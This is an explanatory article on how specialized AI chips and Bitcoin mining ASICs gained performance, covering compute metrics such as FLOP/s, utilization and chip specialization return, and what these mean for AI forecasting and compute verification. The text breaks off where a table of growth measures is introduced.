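# How Specialized Chips Affect AI Timelines and the Verification of Compute Use

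## What is a specialized chip, and how are AI compute and its use measured?

A specialized chip is an integrated circuit that does fewer kinds of calculation than a general-purpose processor but does them faster or with less energy. Most AI runs on such chips. An accelerator is a chip that speeds up one class of work. In AI, that work is mostly arithmetic on matrices, the large grids of numbers that make up a neural network. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a chip designed for one application, such as mining Bitcoin.

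People trying to forecast or govern AI have two questions about specialized chips. They want to know whether the computing power available to AI, or "compute", could grow faster than past trends suggest and so bring forward the arrival of more capable systems. They also want to know whether outsiders could check how many AI chips a company or state holds, where they are and what they have computed, as any agreement to limit AI development would require. Forecasters estimate how much compute developers will have by multiplying the number of chips by the work each can do, and inspectors estimate how much one developer has used in much the same way. If a new chip does far more useful work than its data sheet suggests, both estimates will be too low.

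### From general to narrow

A central processing unit (CPU) can run any program. It processes a few instructions at a time and uses much of its silicon to help unpredictable programs run quickly, with features such as caches that hold recent data close by and circuits that guess which instruction will come next. This design makes CPUs poor value for neural networks. According to CSET's *AI Chips*, a 2020 study from a Georgetown University research centre, running an AI application on general-purpose or older AI chips can cost tens to thousands of times more than on leading-edge AI chips.

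A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of small cores that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but matrix multiplication has the same repetitive structure. According to TechTarget, a GPU is extremely poor at booting a computer or running an operating system, so a CPU always manages it. Nvidia later added Tensor Cores, blocks of circuitry that only multiply matrices. A GPU with such units can still run scientific simulations or draw graphics, but those programs get little of its advertised AI speed. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the GPU's place as the default AI chip as much to the software and tools around it as to its architecture.

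Google went further with its tensor processing unit (TPU), which it has run in its data centres since 2015. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) traces the project to a 2013 projection that Google would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. The first TPU did only inference, which means running a finished model to get an answer. Training means making or changing a model by using many examples to adjust its weights, the numbers inside the network. The chip had 65,536 units at its centre that each multiplied and added 8-bit numbers. Control logic took up only 2% of the silicon because the designers left out caches, branch prediction and most of the other devices that help a CPU with unpredictable code. The chip ran Google's own workloads 15 to 30 times faster than the CPU and GPU of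 its day. Google kept buying GPUs for training, which the first TPU could not do.

Later TPUs can also train models, but Google has since begun to make separate designs for training and inference again. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes one design for large-scale training (TPU 8t) and another for running models (TPU 8i), though each can do both. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page now lists two more, one for very long inputs and one for confidential inference. Other firms sell inference-only chips. Nvidia reportedly paid $20 billion in December 2025 to license the inference technology of the start-up Groq and announced a chip based on it the following March (*AMD收购Taalas*, a 2026 Chinese trade-press report by CBINEWS).

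The most specialized AI chips have a single model built into their circuits. The Toronto start-up Taalas builds the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, into the transistors of its HC1 chip, so the chip never has to fetch them from separate memory. *The path to ubiquitous AI*, by Taalas chief executive Bajic, reports 17,000 tokens (word fragments) per second for each user, nearly ten times the speed of the best rival in the company's own comparison. The finished chip can run only that model, apart from small add-on adjustments, and its coarse 3-bit and 6-bit numbers reduce quality somewhat. Each new model needs a new chip, which Taalas says takes two months, and CBINEWS reports that only two of the chip's more than 100 layers have to change. In August 2026, the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy Taalas, a deal that Lilly (2026), in *AMD Buys Startup Taalas To Bake AI Models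 Straight Into Silicon*, presents as a way around the limits of memory bandwidth and power.

Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) fall outside this sequence because their owners can reconfigure the circuits after manufacture. This flexibility makes them somewhat slower. CSET's *Why AI Chips Matter* counts them as AI chips, along with GPUs and some ASICs.

### Operations, number formats and memory bandwidth

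The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as one multiplication or one addition. FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP/s measures the rate at which a chip does it. A petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ operations per second. Lennart Heim's 2021 series *Transformative AI and Compute* compares the amount of work to a distance, which takes more or less time to travel depending on the vehicle. Counts can differ because chips often multiply and add in a single step, which some people count as one operation and others as two.

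A FLOP/s figure also means little without the number format, which is how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Using fewer bits allows smaller circuits and reduces data traffic. Jouppi and colleagues note that multiplying 8-bit integers can take a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the chip area of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers. Fewer bits also mean coarser rounding, which inference tolerates better than training. Developers have nonetheless moved parts of training from 16 bits to 8, and some now train with 4. Vendors' headline figures also typically assume "structured sparsity", a regular pattern of zeros that lets the chip skip half the multiplications. The widely quoted figure for Nvidia's Blackwell chips is 18 to 20 petaFLOP/s at 4 bits, but *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* puts their speed on ordinary dense matrices at about half that.

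Peak FLOP/s assumes that the numbers arrive in time. Memory bandwidth, the bytes per second a chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units, often prevents this. Engineers capture the limit in the "roofline" model:

achievable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × FLOP per byte fetched)

To reach its peak speed, the first TPU had to do about 1,350 multiply-and-add steps for every byte of weights it fetched, but four of the six networks that Jouppi and colleagues measured did only 64 to 200. Across all six, the chip averaged 21.4 trillion operations per second out of a possible 92 trillion. In the team's performance model, making the memory four times as fast tripled average performance, while making the clock four times as fast barely helped the four networks limited by memory speed.

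### Effective compute

Four factors multiply together to give the compute that counts for AI progress:

effective compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × algorithmic gain

Utilization is the share of peak FLOP/s that a real workload achieves. Algorithmic gain is the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. *Transformative AI and Compute* cites an OpenAI analysis in which newer methods matched AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, with 44 times less compute. Multiplying the number of chips by peak FLOP/s per chip, utilization and algorithmic gain gives a rate of effective compute, and multiplying that rate by running time gives a total. Doubling utilization therefore has the same effect as doubling the number of chips.

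Specialization directly affects the second and third factors, peak FLOP/s and utilization. Designers raise peak FLOP/s by giving more of the silicon to arithmetic and using fewer bits per number. They raise utilization by matching memory and networking to the expected workload, but a chip can still be a poor match for some models. For example, one image-recognition network on the first TPU had layers too shallow to fill the matrix unit, so even in active cycles only about half of the 65,536 multipliers held useful weights. Specialization affects the other two factors indirectly. A budget buys more chips if each is cheaper, and rounding that makes a model's answers worse offsets some of the algorithmic gain. Researchers separate the effect of design from that of better transistors with the chip specialization return (CSR), which is a chip's gain in performance divided by the gain that better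 transistors alone would have given.

Google's two TPU designs show why the second and third factors belong together. Suppose a server writes text for 100 users at once, using a model with 4-bit weights. At each step the chip fetches a weight, which takes up half a byte, and uses it for one multiplication and one addition per user. That makes 200 FLOP per half-byte, or 400 FLOP per byte. When the same chip reads a 1,000-token prompt it can use each weight for all 1,000 tokens, which makes 4,000 FLOP per byte. Putting the specifications from Gupta and Mugazambi into the roofline formula gives these ceilings:

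| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at 4 bits (petaFLOP/s) | 12.6 | 10.1 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 6,528 | 8,601 |
| Writing text for 100 users (petaFLOP/s) | 2.6 (21% of peak) | 3.4 (34% of peak) |
| Reading a 1,000-token prompt (petaFLOP/s) | 12.6 | 10.1 |

TPU 8i has a fifth less peak performance but generates text about a third faster. Above about 1,550 FLOP per byte, or about 390 simultaneous users, the other chip is faster. This calculation leaves out the memory traffic for each user's conversation so far and the network between chips, so both chips would be slower in practice.

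### How much of the peak do developers use?

The standard measure for training is model FLOP utilization (MFU):

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ peak FLOP/s

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter (essentially a weight) for each token, plus a term that grows with the length of the text. Running the model forward takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working backward to find the corrections takes about twice as much work as that. MFU differs from the "GPU utilization" that monitoring software displays. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that a chip waiting on memory can look fully busy while its MFU is low.

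*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports an MFU of 38 to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024. MFU fell from 43% on about 8,000 GPUs to 41% on 16,000. An earlier run on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips reached 46.2%, according to *MLSYSIM* (2026). *Reproducible MFU optimization techniques*, from the cloud company Lambda, describes 35 to 45% as the industry norm and claims that tuning raises MFU above 60% on Blackwell GPUs, which Lambda rents out.

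A more recent run had a far lower MFU. The AI company Reflection released its Beam model in November 2026, and its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21% in steady operation and 18% on average. In later training on longer texts, MFU was 13.7% and then 7.7%, though some of that fall is probably due to the counting, because Reflection leaves out the part of the work that grows with text length. The run also lost time to breakdowns. Over 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs, Reflection had to restart it 103 times, and only 77% of the time went into progress that it kept. Multiplying the 18% average by 77% gives about 14% of peak.

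The size of the run allows a rough check. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token, and Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The GPUs could have done 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at peak in the same period, so the run used about 13% of their capacity. A forecaster who assumes 40% for every large run can therefore be wrong by a factor of three. This doesn't show that utilization is falling across the industry, because Beam's design differs from that of models such as Llama 3.1 405B. Beam is a "mixture of experts", which uses under 5% of its 501 billion parameters for each token, whereas Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its parameters.

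For inference on the Nvidia H100, the planning tool in *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) assumes 45% utilization while the chip processes a prompt and 30% while it generates output, because generation does less arithmetic per byte of data moved. The choice of number format also makes utilization figures harder to compare. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) measures 4-bit training against the chip's 16-bit peak, so utilization could in principle exceed 100%.

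### What a verifier may want to know

People who work on verification are interested in compute because it is physical. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but large AI projects also need buildings full of chips, and a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. The board's list of checkable properties ranges from the number of chips to the data used to train a model. The properties that concern hardware can be grouped into three questions.

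Sales records, factory output and electricity use can help estimate how many chips exist. Because chips differ in performance, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's peak performance with that of an Nvidia H100. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Both units are based on peak performance, so a count in either unit reflects the number of chips and their peak performance, but not how much they were used. An inspector who knew everything about Reflection's GPUs except their utilization could have concluded only that the run used at most 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is eight times the real amount.

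*Where are the chips?* Location matters because export rules and treaties apply to territories, and smugglers can move a chip after its sale. But knowing where a chip is doesn't establish who is using it, since a developer can rent capacity in another country. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions this workaround.

An inspector may want to know whether the chips were training a model or only running one, which model it was, and how much computation was involved. Proposed methods for checking this include attestation, in which a device cryptographically signs a statement about its identity and the software it is running, and recomputation, in which a checker reruns part of the declared work and compares the results. Some proposals rely on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features of a chip or server that report, prove or limit how it is used. The type of chip also limits what it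 could have run. A modern GPU could have trained a language model, served one to customers or simulated the weather, but Google's first TPU could only have run networks that were already trained, and an HC1 could only have run Llama 3.1 8B.

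## What did Bitcoin mining show about the gains from specialization?

Bitcoin miners moved from ordinary processors to single-purpose chips between January 2009 and January 2013. Because they have run the same calculation throughout, their history shows how much chips can gain from specialization when the task stays fixed, and how soon the gains from better design run out.

### A calculation suited to hardware

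Bitcoin is a digital currency that records payments in a public chain of "blocks". To add a block and collect the reward, a miner has to find a number, called a nonce, that gives the block a low enough hash. The hash is a 256-bit number that Bitcoin computes by applying SHA-256, a standard scrambling function, twice. Nobody knows how to work backwards from a low hash to a nonce, so miners try one nonce after another. By July 2017, a successful search took about 2⁷¹ tries, according to *The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware* (Taylor, 2017).

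SHA-256 puts its data through 64 rounds of 32-bit additions, bit rotations and simple logical operations. Each round needs the result of the one before, but every nonce is a separate problem, so a miner can test any number at once. For every step, a CPU or GPU has to fetch and decode an instruction, read the data from a register and write the result back. An ASIC needs only a few transistors and wires for the same step, as Khoury (2019) explains in *ECIP 1070*, a rejected proposal to change how the cryptocurrency Ethereum Classic was mined. Designers can also lay out all 64 rounds in sequence like a production line, with a new nonce entering every clock cycle. The circuit needs hardly any memory and exchanges very little data with the outside.

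Miners also had an unusually strong reason to buy faster hardware. Every 2,016 blocks, the Bitcoin software adjusts the mining difficulty so that a new block appears about every ten minutes, however much hardware is running. A faster chip therefore gives its owner a larger share of a fixed reward until others buy it too. Taylor calculates that, at the average rate of difficulty growth up to 2017, a machine earned 57% of its lifetime bitcoins in its first three months.

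### From CPUs to ASICs

Early miners used their home computers. According to CoinDesk (2020), the first big change in hardware came shortly after bitcoins acquired a market price in 2010. Software for mining on GPUs appeared that autumn, and code for FPGAs followed in June 2011. The first ASIC miner appeared in January 2013. The table gives an example of each type of hardware, with energy use calculated from Taylor's figures for speed and power. Miners measure energy use in joules per terahash (J/TH), the energy needed for a trillion hashes.

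| Hardware | Speed (billion hashes per second) | Energy (J/TH) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU (Intel Core i7-990X) | 0.033 | – |
| GPU (AMD 7970) | 0.675 | about 300,000 |
| Board with four FPGAs | 0.86 | about 45,000 |
| Early ASIC miner (Butterfly Labs Jalapeno) | 4.5 | about 6,000 |
| Later ASIC miner (Bitmain Antminer S9, with 189 chips) | 13,500 | 98 |

FPGAs cost more than GPUs for the same speed, and took a year or two to pay back the difference through lower electricity bills. Most never did, because ASICs arrived first. In June 2012, Butterfly Labs, a Kansas company, began taking orders for ASIC machines meant to earn 20 to 50 times as many bitcoins per dollar as a GPU. The machines shipped late, and their chips used four to eight times as much power as planned, but they still needed only about a seventh of the energy of an FPGA for the same work. Soon, only ASICs could mine Bitcoin profitably.

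### Separating design from transistors

The Antminer S9 used about a sixtieth of the energy per hash of the Jalapeno. Both use ASICs built for the same function, but the S9's chips also had much smaller transistors. *The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) introduced the chip specialization return (CSR) to measure how much of such a gain comes from design.

The total gain is easy to measure by running the same task on both chips. To estimate the part that comes from better transistors, Fuchs and Wentzlaff built a model from the data sheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. The model's inputs are a chip's area or transistor count, clock speed, power limit and manufacturing process. Engineers name processes by a length in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means smaller transistors.

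The model first estimates how many transistors fit on the chip. The best fit to the data sheets was

transistors = 4.99 billion × (area in mm² ÷ process in nm, squared)^0.877

For a 100 mm² chip, this gives 0.8 billion transistors at 28 nm and 2.2 billion at 16 nm. The increase is 2.7 times, less than the 3.1 times expected from geometry alone. The exponent is below 1 because designers of large chips find it harder to fill all the space. The model then calculates how fast the transistors can switch and how many can run at once without exceeding the power limit. For a very large 5 nm chip, a limit of 800 watts removes about 70% of the potential speed.

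For Bitcoin, Fuchs and Wentzlaff measured hashes per second per square millimetre of chip. Between late 2012 and mid-2016, ASICs improved 510-fold on this measure, and the model attributes a factor of 307 to better transistors:

CSR = total gain ÷ gain from physical improvement = 510 ÷ 307 ≈ 1.7

Performance doubled nine times, and better design accounts for less than one of those doublings. Elsewhere, the paper gives rounder figures of almost 600-fold in total, 300-fold from transistors and about twofold from design. CSR didn't rise in the last two years of the data, and CSR for energy efficiency fell after the first ASICs.

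The best ASIC did about 600,000 times as much hashing per square millimetre as the baseline CPU, an AMD Athlon 64, and about 600 times as much as the first ASIC. The first ASIC was therefore roughly 1,000 times better than the CPU. Better transistors can explain little of that gain, because the first ASICs used a 130 nm process that was about a decade old. Over the whole history, specialization contributed a factor of perhaps 2,000 and transistors about 300, but almost all of the specialization gain came with the move from CPUs to ASICs.

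ASICs kept their lead of about a thousandfold over general-purpose chips, but that lead hardly grew afterward. A CSR of 1.7 therefore doesn't mean that a general-purpose chip would have done nearly as well. Forecasters should treat a change of platform as a single jump rather than extend it into a trend.

Much of the transistor gain was also a one-time jump. Mining companies began with old, cheap processes and then caught up with the rest of the industry, going from 110 nm to 28 nm in 15 months. By mid-2015 they had reached 16 nm, then the most advanced process. The leading AI chips already use advanced processes, so their makers cannot get the same gain from catching up.

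### Why the design gains ran out

Fuchs and Wentzlaff divide chip design techniques into three kinds. Designers can simplify circuits by leaving out whatever the task doesn't need, copy a circuit many times so the copies work in parallel, or build special circuits for particular steps. In simulations of 16 applications, from encryption to sorting, parallel copies gave most of the speedup, and better transistors gave most of the energy savings. Both gains depend on manufacturing, since extra copies need extra transistors.

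Once designers had laid out the 64 rounds of SHA-256, they had little left to simplify. The best-known later improvement, ASICBoost, shares work between hashes and gave a one-time gain of 20%. In a blog post for SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, Fuchs and Wentzlaff call this problem "computational confinement". They note that, paradoxically, designers run out of ideas soonest on simple, stable and highly parallel tasks, which are the easiest to build chips for.

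The table includes three other kinds of chip for comparison. The last two columns show how much more improvement Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected before transistors stopped shrinking.

| Task and chip | Speed gain | CSR for speed | Further speed | Further energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining on ASICs | 510–600× | 1.7–2× | 2–20× | 1.4–5× |
| Video decoding on ASICs | 64× | below 1× for the fastest | 3–130× | 1.2–14× |
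| Game graphics on GPUs | 13–16× | 1.0–1.6× | 1.4–2.5× | 1.4–1.7× |
| Image recognition on FPGAs | 9–24× | up to 6× | 2.1–3.4× | 2.7–3.5× |

The video decoders date from 2006 to 2017. The fastest had about 36 times as many transistors as the oldest and made slightly worse use of them. For graphics, Fuchs and Wentzlaff compared frame rates in 24 games. The first GPU design on a new process usually had a lower CSR than its predecessor, and later designs on that process recovered the loss. From 65 nm to 16 nm, the two effects nearly cancelled out.

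Neural networks were the exception. Research groups had published FPGA versions of two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-16, over about four years. All of them used 28 nm or 20 nm chips, so better transistors could explain only part of the improvement, and CSR rose as much as sixfold. AlexNet improved more than VGG-16, which strained the chip more because it used about three times as much data and 20 times as many operations per image. The fastest versions of each network were faster because they used more of the FPGA, and their CSR was no higher than that of earlier versions. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected returns to level off as the field matured.

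Using the sixfold figure in forecasts of AI compute could count some gains twice, because CSR covers everything except the physical chip, including software and algorithms. One of the AlexNet designs, for example, used the Winograd transform, a mathematical shortcut that reduces the number of multiplications. That shortcut could also count as algorithmic gain in the formula for effective compute, so multiplying the full CSR by a separate estimate of algorithmic progress would count it twice.

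### The predicted wall and the record since 2019

The "accelerator wall" of the paper's title is the best performance a type of chip can reach once transistors stop improving. To estimate it, Fuchs and Wentzlaff took the best chips at each level of physical capability and drew two curves through them. The optimistic curve is a straight line, so each additional unit of physical capability adds the same amount of performance. The pessimistic curve is logarithmic, so each doubling adds the same amount. They extended the curves to a 5 nm chip, which the industry roadmap of the time treated as the point where transistors would stop improving.

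The curves put the limit on the energy efficiency of Bitcoin chips at 24 or 82 billion hashes per joule, which is 41 or 12 joules per terahash (J/TH). Fuchs and Wentzlaff thought the logarithmic curve, which gives 41 J/TH, generally fitted energy efficiency better, so that limit was the likelier one.

Miners passed that limit quickly. According to D-Central's *The Next Generation of Bitcoin Mining Hardware*, a page by a company that sells mining machines, leading models needed 29.5 J/TH in 2020, 21.5 in 2022 and 15.0 in 2024. The best machines of 2026 also beat the optimistic limit. TheEnergyMag's *Bitmain Unveils S23 Bitcoin Miner Touting 9.5 J/TH Efficiency* (2025) describes a water-cooled machine from the market leader, and Bitdeer (2026) advertises one at 9.45 J/TH. These figures cover whole machines, including losses outside the chips, so the chips themselves use less energy. ForkLog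 reports that an earlier Bitdeer chip needed 9.7 J/TH in tests, while the company expected 11 to 12 from the finished machine.

The forecast failed mainly because transistors continued to shrink. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025), the most advanced mining chips of 2024 were made at 3 nm. But the logarithmic curve was also too pessimistic, since the machines of 2020 had already beaten a limit meant for the final generation of transistors.

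Progress did slow down sharply, as this table of energy efficiency shows:

| Period | Start (J/TH) | End (J/TH) | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2017 | 6,000 | 98 | 2.8× |
| 2017–2020 | 98 | 29.5 | 1.5× |
| 2020–2024 | 29.5 | 15.0 | 1.18× |
| 2024–2026, air-cooled | 15.0 | 11 | 1.17× |
| 2024–2026, best water-cooled | 15.0 | 9.5 | 1.26× |

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance attributes the slowdown to the growing difficulty of shrinking transistors, and sees renewed progress since 2023. The figures for air-cooled machines don't show this renewed progress, and the larger gain in the last row comes partly from switching to water cooling. Manufacturers have also promised more than they delivered. The Cambridge report shows a projection of 5.5 J/TH for 2025, but every machine on sale a year later used much more energy per terahash.

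Rival designs have also become similarly efficient. The Block's *Auradine unveils new Teraflux bitcoin mining ASICs, claiming 9.8 J/TH efficiency* (2025) reports that figure for the best machine from Auradine, a third manufacturer. The three companies' figures are within 4% of each other, which is less than the 5% tolerance on Bitdeer's own figure. Fuchs and Wentzlaff would expect this in a mature field, though access to similar manufacturing processes could also explain it. All these figures come from the manufacturers, and Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining ASIC Machines for 2026* describes those for the newest models as indicative rather than proven.

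The machines in use are much less efficient than the best on sale. In June 2024, the miners in the Cambridge survey, who represented almost half of the world's Bitcoin hashing, averaged 28.2 J/TH, while the best machine needed 12. Better machines haven't reduced total energy use. From the start of 2021 to the end of 2024, efficiency improved 2.6-fold, but the network's hashing speed rose 5.6-fold, so its electricity use still rose 2.1-fold. Preliminary results from the next Cambridge survey put electricity use at 190 terawatt-hours a year in December 2025, up 38% in 18 months, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026).

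### How far does the analogy with AI hold?

Bitcoin mining is close to the ideal case for specialization, since SHA-256 never changes and needs almost no memory. AI models do change, and their weights can fill many gigabytes. Other cryptocurrencies help to show how much this matters, because some of their designers deliberately chose calculations that would give ASICs little advantage. Khoury estimates how much more efficient an ASIC could be than general-purpose hardware for several of them:

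| Mining calculation | Demands on the chip | Possible gain from an ASIC |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 (Bitcoin) | Fixed steps, almost no memory | about 1,000× |
| Equihash | About 150 megabytes of working data | about 100× |
| CryptoNight | 2 megabytes for each hashing core, less arithmetic | about 50× |
| Ethash (Ethereum until 2022) | Constant reads from a very large table in external memory | about 2× |
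| ProgPoW (proposed) | Memory reads plus a program that changes every few minutes | 1.1–1.2× |

These estimates come from people campaigning for ProgPoW, who had an interest in making its gap look small and the others large. The SHA-256 figure is at least plausible. By Taylor's numbers, the first ASICs, which had a flawed design and old transistors, used a fiftieth of the energy of a GPU, and the S9, which had new transistors, used a three-thousandth.

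The estimates fall for two reasons. Ethash does so little arithmetic on each piece of data that memory access limits a chip's speed. An ASIC can leave out most of a GPU, but it still needs the same memory and has to read it just as often. ProgPoW adds a random sequence of operations that changes every 2 to 12 minutes, so the chip has to stay programmable, and a programmable chip with fast memory is more or less a GPU.

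AI has milder forms of both problems. Memory bandwidth limits text generation for a modest number of users, as it limits Ethash, while training and reading long prompts are closer to SHA-256. AI developers revise their models over months rather than minutes, and nearly all of the models still rely on matrix multiplication. A chipmaker can safely build that operation into hardware, but takes a much bigger risk by building in the rest of the model, as Taalas did with the HC1.

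AI also starts from more specialized hardware than Bitcoin mining did. Bitcoin's thousandfold gain was relative to CPUs, whereas AI developers already use GPUs with Tensor Cores or chips such as the TPU. They have therefore already had much of the gain from changing platform, and a new ASIC has to compete with those chips.

Bitcoin may, however, understate what AI chip designers can achieve, because miners cannot change the calculation their chips perform. SHA-256 requires miners to use 32-bit additions, whereas AI developers can use smaller numbers, which makes their chips run faster. They can also redesign a model to suit the chip. This flexibility helps to explain why Fuchs and Wentzlaff found that better design was still producing gains for neural networks after it had stopped doing so for Bitcoin.

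## How much of the past growth in AI chip performance came from specialization?

Most of the past improvement in AI chips came from specialization, whereas Bitcoin's ASICs improved mostly through better transistors. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, estimates that the company's chips became about 1,000 times faster at running neural networks in ten years, and that better manufacturing contributed a factor of only 2.5. Nearly all the rest came from fitting the chips to neural networks. Anyone who extrapolates this growth is therefore already assuming a lot more specialization.

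### What the first TPU gained from design

Google's first TPU is a fairly clean test of how much specialized design helps, because its transistors were no better than those of the chips it was compared with. Jouppi and colleagues compared the 28 nm TPU with Nvidia's K80 GPU, also 28 nm, and an Intel Haswell CPU made on a newer 22 nm process. The TPU was 15 to 30 times faster than either chip. Excluding the host server's power, it also did about 30 times as much work per watt as the GPU and 80 times as much as the CPU.

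Part of the energy saving comes from reusing data. Reading a number from a large on-chip memory takes much more energy than multiplying it. The TPU's 65,536 multipliers therefore form a grid of 256 rows and 256 columns, known as a systolic array. The chip first loads one weight into each cell. Inputs then enter at the left edge and move across the grid. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its own weight and adds the result to a running sum, which ends up in memory below the grid. The chip reads only 256 inputs per clock cycle but uses each one in 256 multiplications. Fetching a separate input for every multiplication would take 65,536 reads per cycle.

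The TPU also gained from using 8-bit numbers. Its peak was 92 trillion operations per second, 33 times the K80's 2.8 trillion in floating point. With 16-bit weights and inputs, the TPU ran at a quarter of its full speed, which would have cut its lead in peak speed to about eight times.

Google's set-up put the GPU at some disadvantage. The company turned off the K80's Boost mode, which can raise the clock speed by more than half, because the extra heat would have meant fewer cards in each server. Google's services also had to answer users quickly, so the GPU couldn't process enough requests at once to keep its cores busy. But Boost mode could not have closed a gap of 15 times or more, and Google had designed the TPU for services that needed quick answers.

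### Where Nvidia's thousandfold gain came from

Dally's comparison begins with the K20X of 2012, which could do 3.94 trillion operations per second, and ends with the H100 of 2022, which can do 4,000 trillion. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), Dally extended it to the Blackwell B200, at 20,000 trillion. The factors multiply together:

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
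|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Two dies (pieces of silicon) instead of one | – | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× |

Number formats, complex instructions and sparsity are all forms of specialization. Their gains up to the H100 multiply to 400×, or between eight and nine of the ten doublings. Specialization's share was far smaller for Bitcoin ASICs, but that figure only covers gains made after miners had already changed platform. Nvidia's gain includes a similar change of platform, because it is measured from the K20X, a chip for graphics and scientific computing. Nvidia made that change over a decade, within a line of products that it still calls GPUs.

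**Number formats.** The K20X did its neural network arithmetic in 32 bits, the H100 can use 8 and the B200 can use 4. Using fewer bits saves a lot of energy in multiplication, because each bit of one number is multiplied by each bit of the other. Dally's slides give 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for multiplying two 32-bit integers and 0.2 for two 8-bit integers, about 16 times less. The same change reduces the energy of addition only about threefold.

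The Next Platform, a trade publication, divides the thousandfold gain differently, crediting the move from 32 to 8 bits with a factor of 4 and architecture with a factor of 100. That fits the rule of thumb that a chip's speed doubles when the number of bits halves. In both breakdowns, manufacturing accounts for 2.5× and everything else for 400×, so the difference between them doesn't affect how much came from specialization.

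**Complex instructions.** Fetching and decoding an instruction, along with the numbers it uses, costs a GPU about 30 picojoules, however much arithmetic the instruction then does. An instruction that multiplies whole matrices spreads the cost over many operations. The table uses Dally's figures, which assume a 45 nm process throughout:

| Instruction (16-bit) | Operations | Arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead (pJ) | Total per operation (pJ) |
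|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multiplication and addition | 2 | 1.5 | 30 | 15.8 |
| Dot product of four pairs | 8 | 6 | 30 | 4.5 |
| Product of two 4×4 matrices | 128 | 110 | 30 | 1.1 |

Nvidia introduced the matrix instruction in 2017 with its first Tensor Cores. This instruction cut the energy per operation by a factor of 14 compared with single multiplications, close to the factor of 12.5 in Dally's breakdown. CPUs have far more overhead. In Dally's example, a CPU uses 250 picojoules for an instruction whose actual work, a 16-bit addition, needs 0.03 picojoules.

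This gain cannot happen again because little instruction overhead is left to remove. In a lecture for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally put that overhead at about 11% in current GPUs, so a chip with no instructions at all could improve on a GPU by only about a tenth by eliminating it.

Nvidia's chips have supported structured sparsity since 2020. It doubles peak speed only where at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. Excluding this doubling, the gain up to the H100 is about 500×.

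Dally's factors are rounded estimates and don't exactly match the overall improvement. The factors up to the B200 multiply to 2,400× if we leave out the second die, which adds power as well as speed. Dally puts the actual improvement in energy efficiency at 1,250×, about half as much.

### What Blackwell added

The B200 has five times the H100's peak speed, but one factor of two comes from using 4-bit instead of 8-bit numbers and another from having two dies instead of one. When both chips use 8-bit numbers, the B200 reaches 10 petaFLOP/s and the H100 reaches 4, both with sparsity. The B200 is then 2.5 times as fast with twice as many dies, so each die is only about 25% faster.

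Nvidia specialized further with the Blackwell Ultra B300 of 2025. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) note in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the chip's 4-bit speed is 3.1 times its 8-bit speed, while the usual ratio is two. This focus on AI has hurt scientific users. Their simulations often need 64-bit arithmetic, and the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's top GPUs has fallen since the H100. AMD's best GPU of 2025 is only 12% faster than the B300 at 16 bits but 63 times as fast at 64 bits.

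All these figures are for peak performance, which grows at a different rate from the speed users get. On MLPerf, an industry benchmark, the H100 trained models up to 6.7 times as fast as its predecessor, the A100, did when first tested. But by then, better software had made the A100 itself up to 2.5 times as fast. Dividing the two gains leaves about 2.7× for the new chip, somewhat less than the 3.2× rise in peak speed. This comparison is rough because the two maximum gains may come from different tests.

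### Measured trends

Analysts who compare many chips find slower growth than Dally does, largely because they hold the number format fixed. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Rahman found growth of 36% a year at 16 bits and treated matrix units as a separate gain. Del Sozzo and colleagues found growth of 62% a year across 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025. They included matrix units in the trend because these compete with the ordinary cores for space on the chip.

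At the other extreme is "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. It compares a 16-bit figure for 2016 with a 4-bit figure for 2024 that assumes sparsity. The table shows what each measure would mean over a decade:

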